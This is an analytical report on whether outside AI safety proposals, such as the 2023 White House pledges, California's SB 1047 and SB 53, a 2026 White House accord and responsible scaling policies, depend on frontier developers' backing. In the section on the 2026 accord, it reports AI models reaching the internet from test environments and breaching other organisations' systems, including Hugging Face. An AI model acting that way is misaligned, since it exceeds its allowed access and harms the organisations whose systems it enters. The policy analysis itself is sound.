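# Do outside AI safety proposals succeed only when frontier developers back them?

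## What counts as an outside proposal, an endorsement and an adoption?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Since 2023, governments, legislators, researchers and campaign groups have proposed many safety rules for them, such as pre-release tests and independent audits. Some of these outside proposals have become law, some have become public promises by the companies, and many have become neither. The companies openly supported some proposals and fought others, which raises the question of whether their support decides which ones succeed.

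Two early cases suggest that outside AI safety proposals succeed only when frontier developers back them. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised to test their AI systems before release and to report publicly on their capabilities and limits. They agreed to start immediately, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Fourteen months later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk "cautiously supported" it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*.

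Five developers appear often in this history. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes the Claude models and has built much of its reputation on calling for regulation. Google's DeepMind laboratory develops the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for models that anyone could download and modify. xAI, Musk's company, makes Grok. Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia have signed some of the same documents.

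### Why a signed pledge proves little

The pledges and SB 1047 are different kinds of instrument, so the contrast between them is weaker than it looks. A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep. A company policy is a rule that a developer writes for itself. The best-known type is the responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to specified levels of dangerous capability in a model. A code attached to a law, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is a document that companies may sign to show that they meet legal duties, which apply whether or not they sign. A statute is a law that binds everyone it covers.

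A safeguard can move from one kind of instrument to another, such as from a company policy to a bill. When Anthropic backed SB 53, the narrower California bill that followed SB 1047, it cited its own scaling policy as an example of what the bill would require of everyone. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Backs SB 53* that the company argued a legal duty would stop rivals from dropping their safety commitments to gain an edge.

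A company adopts a pledge or company policy by signing it. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the White House pledges as both "proposed" and "enacted" on 21 July 2023. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published a White House accord on AI safety that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had already signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as self-regulation. Neither document could have taken effect for a company that declined to sign. Endorsement and adoption therefore always coincide for pledges, and would do so even if the companies had no political influence.

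Pledges are still evidence about other things, such as what companies will agree to when nothing forces them. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien examined the 2023 text within weeks of its release and noticed a gap on an issue that divided the signatories. Meta was giving away some of its most advanced models, while most other signatories were not. The companies promised to release model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, "only when intended", but the text didn't say how anyone should decide or how safety test results would affect the decision. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups complained more generally that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

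Only binding measures can show whether endorsement predicts the outcome, because a legislature can pass a law that every developer opposes or reject one they all want. A code attached to a law is an intermediate case because regulators can issue it without any company's consent, but each company decides whether to sign.

### Measuring support and success

An endorsement, in the strict sense, is a developer's public, dated statement that it supports a specific text. A clear example is Anthropic's post of 8 September 2025, "Anthropic is endorsing SB 53" (Anthropic, 2025). By contrast, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) expresses support for "thoughtful regulation, rigorous testing of powerful AI systems" and strong safety standards. This statement names no bill, and a company could make it while opposing every bill on offer.

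Between endorsement and outright opposition there is a fair amount of room.

| Stance | What the developer has done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal endorsement | Published a dated statement supporting a specific text | Anthropic on SB 53, 2025 |
| Qualified support | Called the text good on balance, or good if amended, without endorsing it | Anthropic on SB 1047, 2024 |
| Silence | Taken no public position on the text | Common where a trade association speaks instead |
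| Request for changes | Asked for amendments and withheld support | The "oppose unless amended" position in California |
| Opposition | Asked lawmakers or the governor to reject the text | OpenAI, Google and Meta on SB 1047 |

A stance on a proposal applies only to the text as it stood when the stance was taken. In 2025, staff of a California Assembly committee reviewing SB 53 described its supporters as a coalition of technology advocacy groups. A later Assembly analysis listed Anthropic among the supporters and described what had changed in the bill. The maximum civil penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors, and developers no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they used internally. KQED reported that the bill had been narrowed to large AI programs the week before Anthropic's support became public. Anthropic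 endorsed the amended bill, so its statement doesn't show whether it would have supported the earlier version.

Those amendments are examples of dilution, the removal or weakening of requirements before a proposal takes effect. A proposal counts as failed, pending, adopted after dilution, or adopted largely intact. A vetoed bill has failed. A federal bill stays pending until the two-year Congress ends, which is early January 2027 for bills introduced in 2025 and 2026. Distinguishing the two kinds of adoption takes judgment, because amendments can also strengthen a bill or merely tidy it. It also requires an earlier public draft for comparison. The 2023 pledges had none, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the White House gave up to get seven signatures.

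Whether companies then do what they promised, or what the law requires, is a separate question of compliance, since a pledge can go into effect word for word without changing anything.

### Why "the labs" is rarely one actor

Frontier developers disagree a good deal, so "the labs" do not have a single position. They split over SB 1047 in 2024 and over bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2026. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. Anthropic was sceptical, along with Democrats and safety groups who feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

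Trade associations make it harder to tell which developers back a proposal. Anthropic supported SB 53, the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association held out for amendments. The Chamber of Progress counts Google, Amazon and Apple among its members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). By the association's own account, however, its opposition does not count as Google's. In *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, a press release against SB 1047, the Chamber of Progress says that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, and that it holds to its principles even when partners disagree.

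That disclaimer is fair but incomplete, because associations are also useful to companies that would rather not be seen lobbying. When some Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI laws through a tax bill in 2025, companies "largely deferred to trade associations", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. A developer's silence may therefore mean that it is indifferent or that an association is speaking for it.

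A developer's executives can also back different policies from the company itself. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that may spend without limit on elections). Fortune (2025) reported that the new network had $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its targets included Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's AI safety bill, who later lost a congressional primary. Yet in September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company was backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI developers. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) covers both the campaign and Lehane's statement.

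OpenAI says that Brockman acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group speaks for the company. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, then dropped plans to give another $25 million because, he said, it had become a distraction for staff. Some staff pooled more than $200,000 for a rival group, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. OpenAI's separation from the super PAC is open to doubt, since Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane was among those who advised on setting it up.

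The workable rule is to score a developer on what it says in its own name, and to note separately the associations it belongs to and the money it gives. This probably makes companies look more supportive than they are, since they like to announce their support themselves and find it easier to leave opposition to others.

### How far outside is "outside"?

An outside proposal comes from someone other than a frontier developer, but companies often help draft it. The coalition letter of September 2026 is about as far outside as a proposal gets, since the groups asked for mandatory standards set by the government rather than the companies. SB 53 had slightly more industry involvement. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, wrote it to match the findings of a working group that Newsom had set up after his veto. Anthropic describes that group's members as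 academics and industry experts. Companies were more closely involved in the 2023 pledges. The White House brought in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI two months beforehand and held another meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the 2026 accord a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry".

The case furthest from an outside proposal is a bill that a developer writes itself. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had asked what the company's published ideas would look like as legislation, and that the company had shared the text with a small number of offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill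 Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation and finds it inadequate. Mowshowitz accepts that a circulated bill need not contain everything its drafter wants, but reads this draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for a compromise that Mowshowitz considers unacceptable.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Safety advocates thought this weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic then promised to rewrite the part on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. In this case outsiders influenced the developer, which is easy to miss if one looks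 only for the developer's influence on outsiders.

If a member of Congress had introduced the draft before the leak, it would have looked like a legislator's proposal that a developer endorsed. Its success would have shown that a company can get its own bill passed, rather than that an outsider's bill passed because a company approved of it.

### Where a bill can die

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal alone can stop a proposal. A bill has many veto points, most of them unconnected to AI companies, while a pledge has hardly any apart from its signatories.

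In a US state, a bill normally has to pass committees and a floor vote in one chamber and then the other before it goes to the governor for signature. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 cleared two Senate committees in April and May 2025 with no votes against it, passed the full Senate 37 to 0, and passed the Assembly 45 to 7 on 12 September. The Assembly had changed the text, so the Senate had to vote again before the bill could go to Governor Newsom, who signed it.

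The governor is the veto point where one person matters most. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) returned a bill that both chambers had passed. California legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they have not done so for more than forty years. Lobbyists know how rarely vetoes are overridden. New York's legislature passed Bores's bill in June 2025 over the objections of industry groups. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that by November those groups were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it. A New York governor can also negotiate amendments in exchange for signing a bill.

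A bill can stall at more points in Congress. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing, and House and Senate leaders decide which ones reach the floor. Both chambers must pass identical text, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The president can then veto the bill. The Senate can skip the debate and the recorded vote by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this.

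On the day of the 2026 accord, which needed no vote in Congress, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and access to new models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, which was enough to block the request, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His objection blocked only this faster procedure, but he also chairs the Commerce Committee, so he has a say over the ordinary process as well.

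Supporters of a bill have to get it past every one of these people, because any one of them can stop it. Even if developers had the same influence when they support a bill as when they oppose it, we would still expect the bills they oppose to fail more often than the bills they support pass.

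## Did the White House pledges change what developers did?

The document that seven companies signed in July 2023 was three pages long and contained eight commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list them before testing whether the companies kept them. In short, the companies promised to:

1. Attack their own models in search of dangers (red-teaming), using both staff and outsiders. The dangers include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, and harm to society.
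2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and other companies.
3. Protect proprietary and unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways of showing that sound or images came from an AI system.
6. Report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and what people should and shouldn't use them for.
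7. Do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer detection.

The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues treat the White House as the author of the text, but the White House announcement said the companies had "chosen to undertake" the commitments, and no earlier draft is public that could settle who wrote them.

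Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, after it launched Apple Intelligence. Between the first two rounds, the White House changed which models the promises covered. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which made more sense for companies behind the frontier.

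The bigger problem was that the text gave no test for whether a company had kept a promise. It didn't specify how much red-teaming was enough. Under the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally" to aims that include "protecting children", with no indication of what that involves. All sixteen companies also made essentially the same promises, although some largely don't develop models and so had few weights to protect.

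### Scoring the sixteen signatories

To score the companies, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them. For each of the 480 pairings of 16 companies and 30 indicators, two authors independently looked for evidence that the company had done what it promised. They accepted only material the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

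The two scorers, working from the same documents, agreed on whether a company had kept its word in 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They say the ambiguous wording of the commitments was a core source of the disagreements.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta scored 67% each, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%. (Abstracts of other versions of the study give 52% and 54%, but the results section of both full texts puts the figure at 53.3%.)

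Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero there, and none met all three indicators. Companies averaged 34% on rewards for outside bug-hunters, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had signed memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, direct access to their models.

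The highest average score, 92% for watermarking and tracing content, is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those passed automatically. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, but a company with a product to sell would do that without a pledge.

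Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69% against 45% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. One of the 30 indicators gave credit for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, which favored members, but it explains at most about three percentage points of that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledges attracted companies that were already doing much of what they promised, and the high scores are weak evidence that signing changed what they did.

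### Silence, non-compliance and the missing baseline

A zero in this study means that the authors found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't show that the company did nothing. Apart from the sixth commitment, the companies never promised to publish anything, and some had good reasons not to. A detailed public account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. Companies may also lack permission to reveal what they have shared with a government or a competitor.

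This makes the 17% on model weights, the study's most striking number, hard to interpret. The 34% on bug-hunting rewards looks like better evidence of broken promises, because a company gains nothing by keeping secret a reward meant to attract reports from outsiders. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with meeting this commitment through its existing reward programme, but Wang and colleagues withheld the point because Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

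The method can also be too generous. The authors checked whether a company had documented a practice but could not inspect the practice itself. Where a pledge's wording was vague, they gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, even though the authors note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

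An earlier check used a different method and reached similar conclusions. On the first anniversary of the pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside bug reports and public reporting. The agreement between the two checks is somewhat reassuring, though both relied on what the companies chose to disclose.

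Neither exercise can show what the companies would have done without the pledges. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they stood before July 2023, or any company that had never signed. Their search script covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first signatures, so a company could earn a point for a practice it already had that spring. A convincing test would need to apply the same 30 indicators to an earlier date and to a developer, such as xAI, that stayed out of all three rounds.

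The two memoranda with the AI Safety Institute are probably the best candidate for a change that the pledges brought about. Developers could not already have been making agreements with the institute, because it did not exist when the first companies signed the pledges. Other influences also contributed, including an executive order that the White House issued three months after those companies signed.

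### Two executive orders

President Biden signed that order on 30 October 2023, making part of the second commitment compulsory. Companies now had to share safety test results with the government, according to AFP (2026), although the order still "leaned heavily on voluntary commitments". It was in force for about fourteen of the seventeen months between the first pledges and the end of Wang and colleagues' scoring period, which makes their results harder to interpret. Some of what they credited to the companies may have been a response to the order. And a company that sent test results to the government in confidence would have scored zero for it unless it had also told the public.

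President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which he could do without Congress. The compulsory reporting had lasted less than fifteen months. The voluntary pledges stayed in place, but they left a new president little to cancel because the White House had never set up a way to monitor whether companies were keeping them.

Seventeen months later Trump brought back a form of government review, this time voluntary. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order under which companies could give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). A draft Politico published on 22 May allowed 90 days. According to an industry consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*,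 Trump had been due to sign the 90-day version in late May but held off after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter period the AI industry's "latest victory" against federal oversight.

After the order was signed, Kent Walker, Google's head of public affairs, called it an "important step forward", and Anthropic praised it in much the same terms. The review period had already been cut from 90 days to 30, so their praise does not show how either company would have responded to the longer review.

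The order left the details to federal agencies. In early August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed to the resulting framework. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

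This secrecy is a step back from 2023, when the public could read the pledges and argue about whether companies had kept them. Outsiders could not check compliance with the review framework because they did not know what the companies had agreed to. The government was in a better position than in 2023, since early access lets officials test a model themselves. Some secrecy about those tests is reasonable, but it's harder to see why the rules for them should be secret too.

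### The accord of September 2026

Duball gives the title of the White House accord of 29 September 2026 as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump and some reporters called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term he had that day ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures from Trump and one executive from each of the six companies.

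The accord describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of them:

- The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
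- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Recent incidents prompted the passage about hacking. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also reported models getting beyond their test environments. These incidents happened during safety testing of the general kind that the 2023 pledges called for, so the new text addressed a danger that arose from the testing itself.

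The accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that a company's survival was at stake if something went wrong. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". That is a stretch, because in all four layers only a company and its own auditor examine that company. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. But the audit reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers provides for sending them to the government or the public.

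Accounts differ on who wrote the accord. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company leaders had drafted the list of principles. Duball describes it as the White House's plan, which the companies signed on to. If Zuckerberg is right, the accord is barely an outside proposal.

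Much was still unsettled on the day. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". It also reports that Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise and an overseer he would name within days. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Those three are government officials, so the force may give the state a larger role in overseeing the companies than the accord did.

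### 2023 and 2026 compared

| | White House pledges, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Eight commitments, from red-teaming to climate research | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Checks on the companies | Outside red-teaming of models; no monitoring of the promises | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Not among the four layers |
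| Penalty | None | None |
| Signatories | Seven companies, later sixteen | Six companies |
| Relation to law | Lasts until regulation covers the same issues | Codifying the steps "may make sense" over time |

The accord identifies who should do the checking, down to a committee of the board, which the 2023 text never did. That is the only way in which it is more specific, and it is no clearer about the standard a model has to meet. An auditor needs a standard to judge whether a company's controls are working, and until the companies agree on shared ones, that will mostly be the company's own description of its controls. A company with modest controls that work as described could therefore pass.

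The outside auditor is still the biggest improvement. Wang and colleagues could use only the companies' published documents, while an auditor could examine their actual practices, including security measures that companies have good reason to keep private. They had also recommended that companies report publicly on how they were meeting each commitment, for instance six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page listing its promises alongside what it had done to meet them. The accord includes checking but not public reporting, so a board could learn a great deal from a good audit without the public learning anything.

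They also recommended tailoring pledges to each company. The White House had tried this in September 2024, when Meta and Microsoft made different pledges against sexual abuse images. The 2026 accord went back to a common text for all signatories, which included Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, and companies whose main AI product is a chatbot.

The accord has fewer signatories than the 2023 pledges, but it adds xAI. xAI had signed none of the 2023 rounds, although it joined separate commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but did not sign the accord, even though both were among the six highest scorers in the study.

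### A first step towards law, or a replacement for it?

The main argument for pledges is that they are quick to agree. In 2023, companies signed the first ones about two months after their chief executives visited the White House. The 2026 review framework took about as long, from Trump's order to the companies' agreement. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, focus on something other than legal risk, and follow similar rules across countries with different legal systems. These advantages matter when the technology changes faster than legislators can write laws for it.

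Supporters also see pledges as a base for later rules. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. The events of 2023 give this argument some support, since companies promised in July to share safety information with the government and by the end of October had to share their test results. But that duty rested on an executive order, which is easier to remove than a statute, and it disappeared with a change of president.

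Critics worry that pledges replace law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company seem to be doing something significant when it has changed nothing. Legislators may then feel less pressure to act. The administration was open about its preference in September 2026, when Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Senator Cruz blocked Warner's bill the same day.

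That coincidence does not show that the accord prevented a law. The administration already disliked regulation and would probably have opposed new rules without the six signatures, and Cruz could have objected anyway. The 2023 pledges are also evidence against a strong version of the criticism. The White House that obtained them went on to impose compulsory reporting, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 over the opposition of three companies that had signed.

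## How did responsible scaling policies spread?

In the White House pledges of 2023, companies promised to look for dangers in their models, but not to do anything in particular if they found one. A responsible scaling policy commits a company in advance to stronger safeguards if its tests find a specified danger. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By early 2026 governments had begun to require something similar by law.

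### One threshold, from test to pause

OpenAI's version of a responsible scaling policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold, and a model reached Critical, the higher of the two, in 2026. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

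To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset warning score. It can follow these with slower work, such as having human experts attack the model or outsiders evaluate it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

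A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, because insiders could misuse it or it could do harm by itself before release. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those stronger safeguards would be, so its rule for Critical models was to "halt further development" until it had.

The rule soon mattered. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

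According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical.

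This pause is the best evidence that a scaling policy can slow a developer down, but it was not quite the halt the framework described. By mid-August some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements, while a significant share remained paused. Outsiders could hardly tell whether that satisfied the rule, because OpenAI was still writing the relevant standard. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but the update was unfinished when Astra reached that level. The Hugging Face breach would also have been a reason to pause training even without a policy.

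### Where the idea came from

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, a nonprofit project that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, published a general proposal for such policies. ARC Evals became an independent organisation called METR that December, so the proposal is now known as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

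Anthropic published first, but ARC Evals had already been consulting "several parties" about the idea. ARC Evals credited much of the content and design to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded its parent organisation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says the nonprofit introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic (2026) did not mention ARC Evals when it looked back on why it had written its policy.

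The wording of the policies is better evidence than either account. ARC Evals studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", its term for AI agents' ability to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company's earlier policy had a threshold with nearly the same name. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes the same capability as a subject for research. So ARC Evals probably supplied at least part of the first policy's content, though the published documents don't show who drafted what.

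Responsible scaling policies were unusual among outside proposals because they did not require persuading legislators or overruling companies. ARC Evals designed them as a first step that "safety-concerned labs could take themselves". In October 2023 ARC Evals edited its text because readers worried that it would seem to present scaling policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global one. The post *RSPs are pauses done right*, also from that month, argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, while responsible scaling policies were concrete and available.

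On 26 October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic's policy came out, OpenAI announced that it was developing its own framework. It published a first version in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic presents this as a success for its own example, part of a "race to the top" in which companies push each other to improve. There is some evidence for this. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges a parallel between two of its internal reports and Anthropic's, and credits Meta's policy with informing its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

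But governments were also pushing in the same direction. ARC Evals pointed out that the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a California state senator had both discussed responsible scaling. OpenAI made its announcement in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, which AGORA lists as a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Because rivals and a government were both asking, it's hard to say which influenced OpenAI.

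### Seoul, May 2024

Governments alone made the next push, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The group was more international than the White House signatories. It included Mistral from France, Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea, as well as the main American developers.

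Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out the threshold at which a risk would become intolerable and how the company would stay below it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. The details were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

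METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in the edition published the month after that summit, counted twelve published policies, so at most twelve of the twenty signatories met the deadline. A year later the count had not risen. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), last revised in March 2026, also had twelve to assess.

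METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the others. 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

Twelve of the twenty companies published the policy they had promised, which is a poor result. But of those twelve, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a policy before the summit. The other nine, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, produced theirs within ten months of it. Some of them might have done so anyway, but this is better evidence that an outside request changed behaviour than the White House pledges offer, because many of the practices in those pledges may have existed before anyone signed.

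Publishing a framework is weak evidence that a company is safe. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave three companies failing grades in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, Mistral had signed but published none, and DeepSeek had never signed.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models, but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Within two years of the promise, the first company to adopt a scaling policy withdrew its own unconditional version.

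### How the policies changed

Anthropic had adjusted its policy before. In October 2024 it admitted to a few lapses in the policy's first year, which it thought had posed little risk. One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month limit, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The new version extended the limit to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, the company dropped the requirement that those safeguards stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Both changes made the policy easier to comply with, though Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each.

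The rewrite of February 2026 was much bigger. OpenAI had rewritten its framework the previous April.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on pausing | Train or deploy only with adequate safeguards in place | Promise to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Anthropic on thresholds | Numbered safety levels with required safeguards | "A strong argument" that the risk is under control |
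| Anthropic on rivals | Same safeguards whatever other companies do | Strictest measures recommended to the whole industry, not promised alone |
| OpenAI on thresholds | Low, medium, high and critical; persuasion included | High and Critical; persuasion removed |

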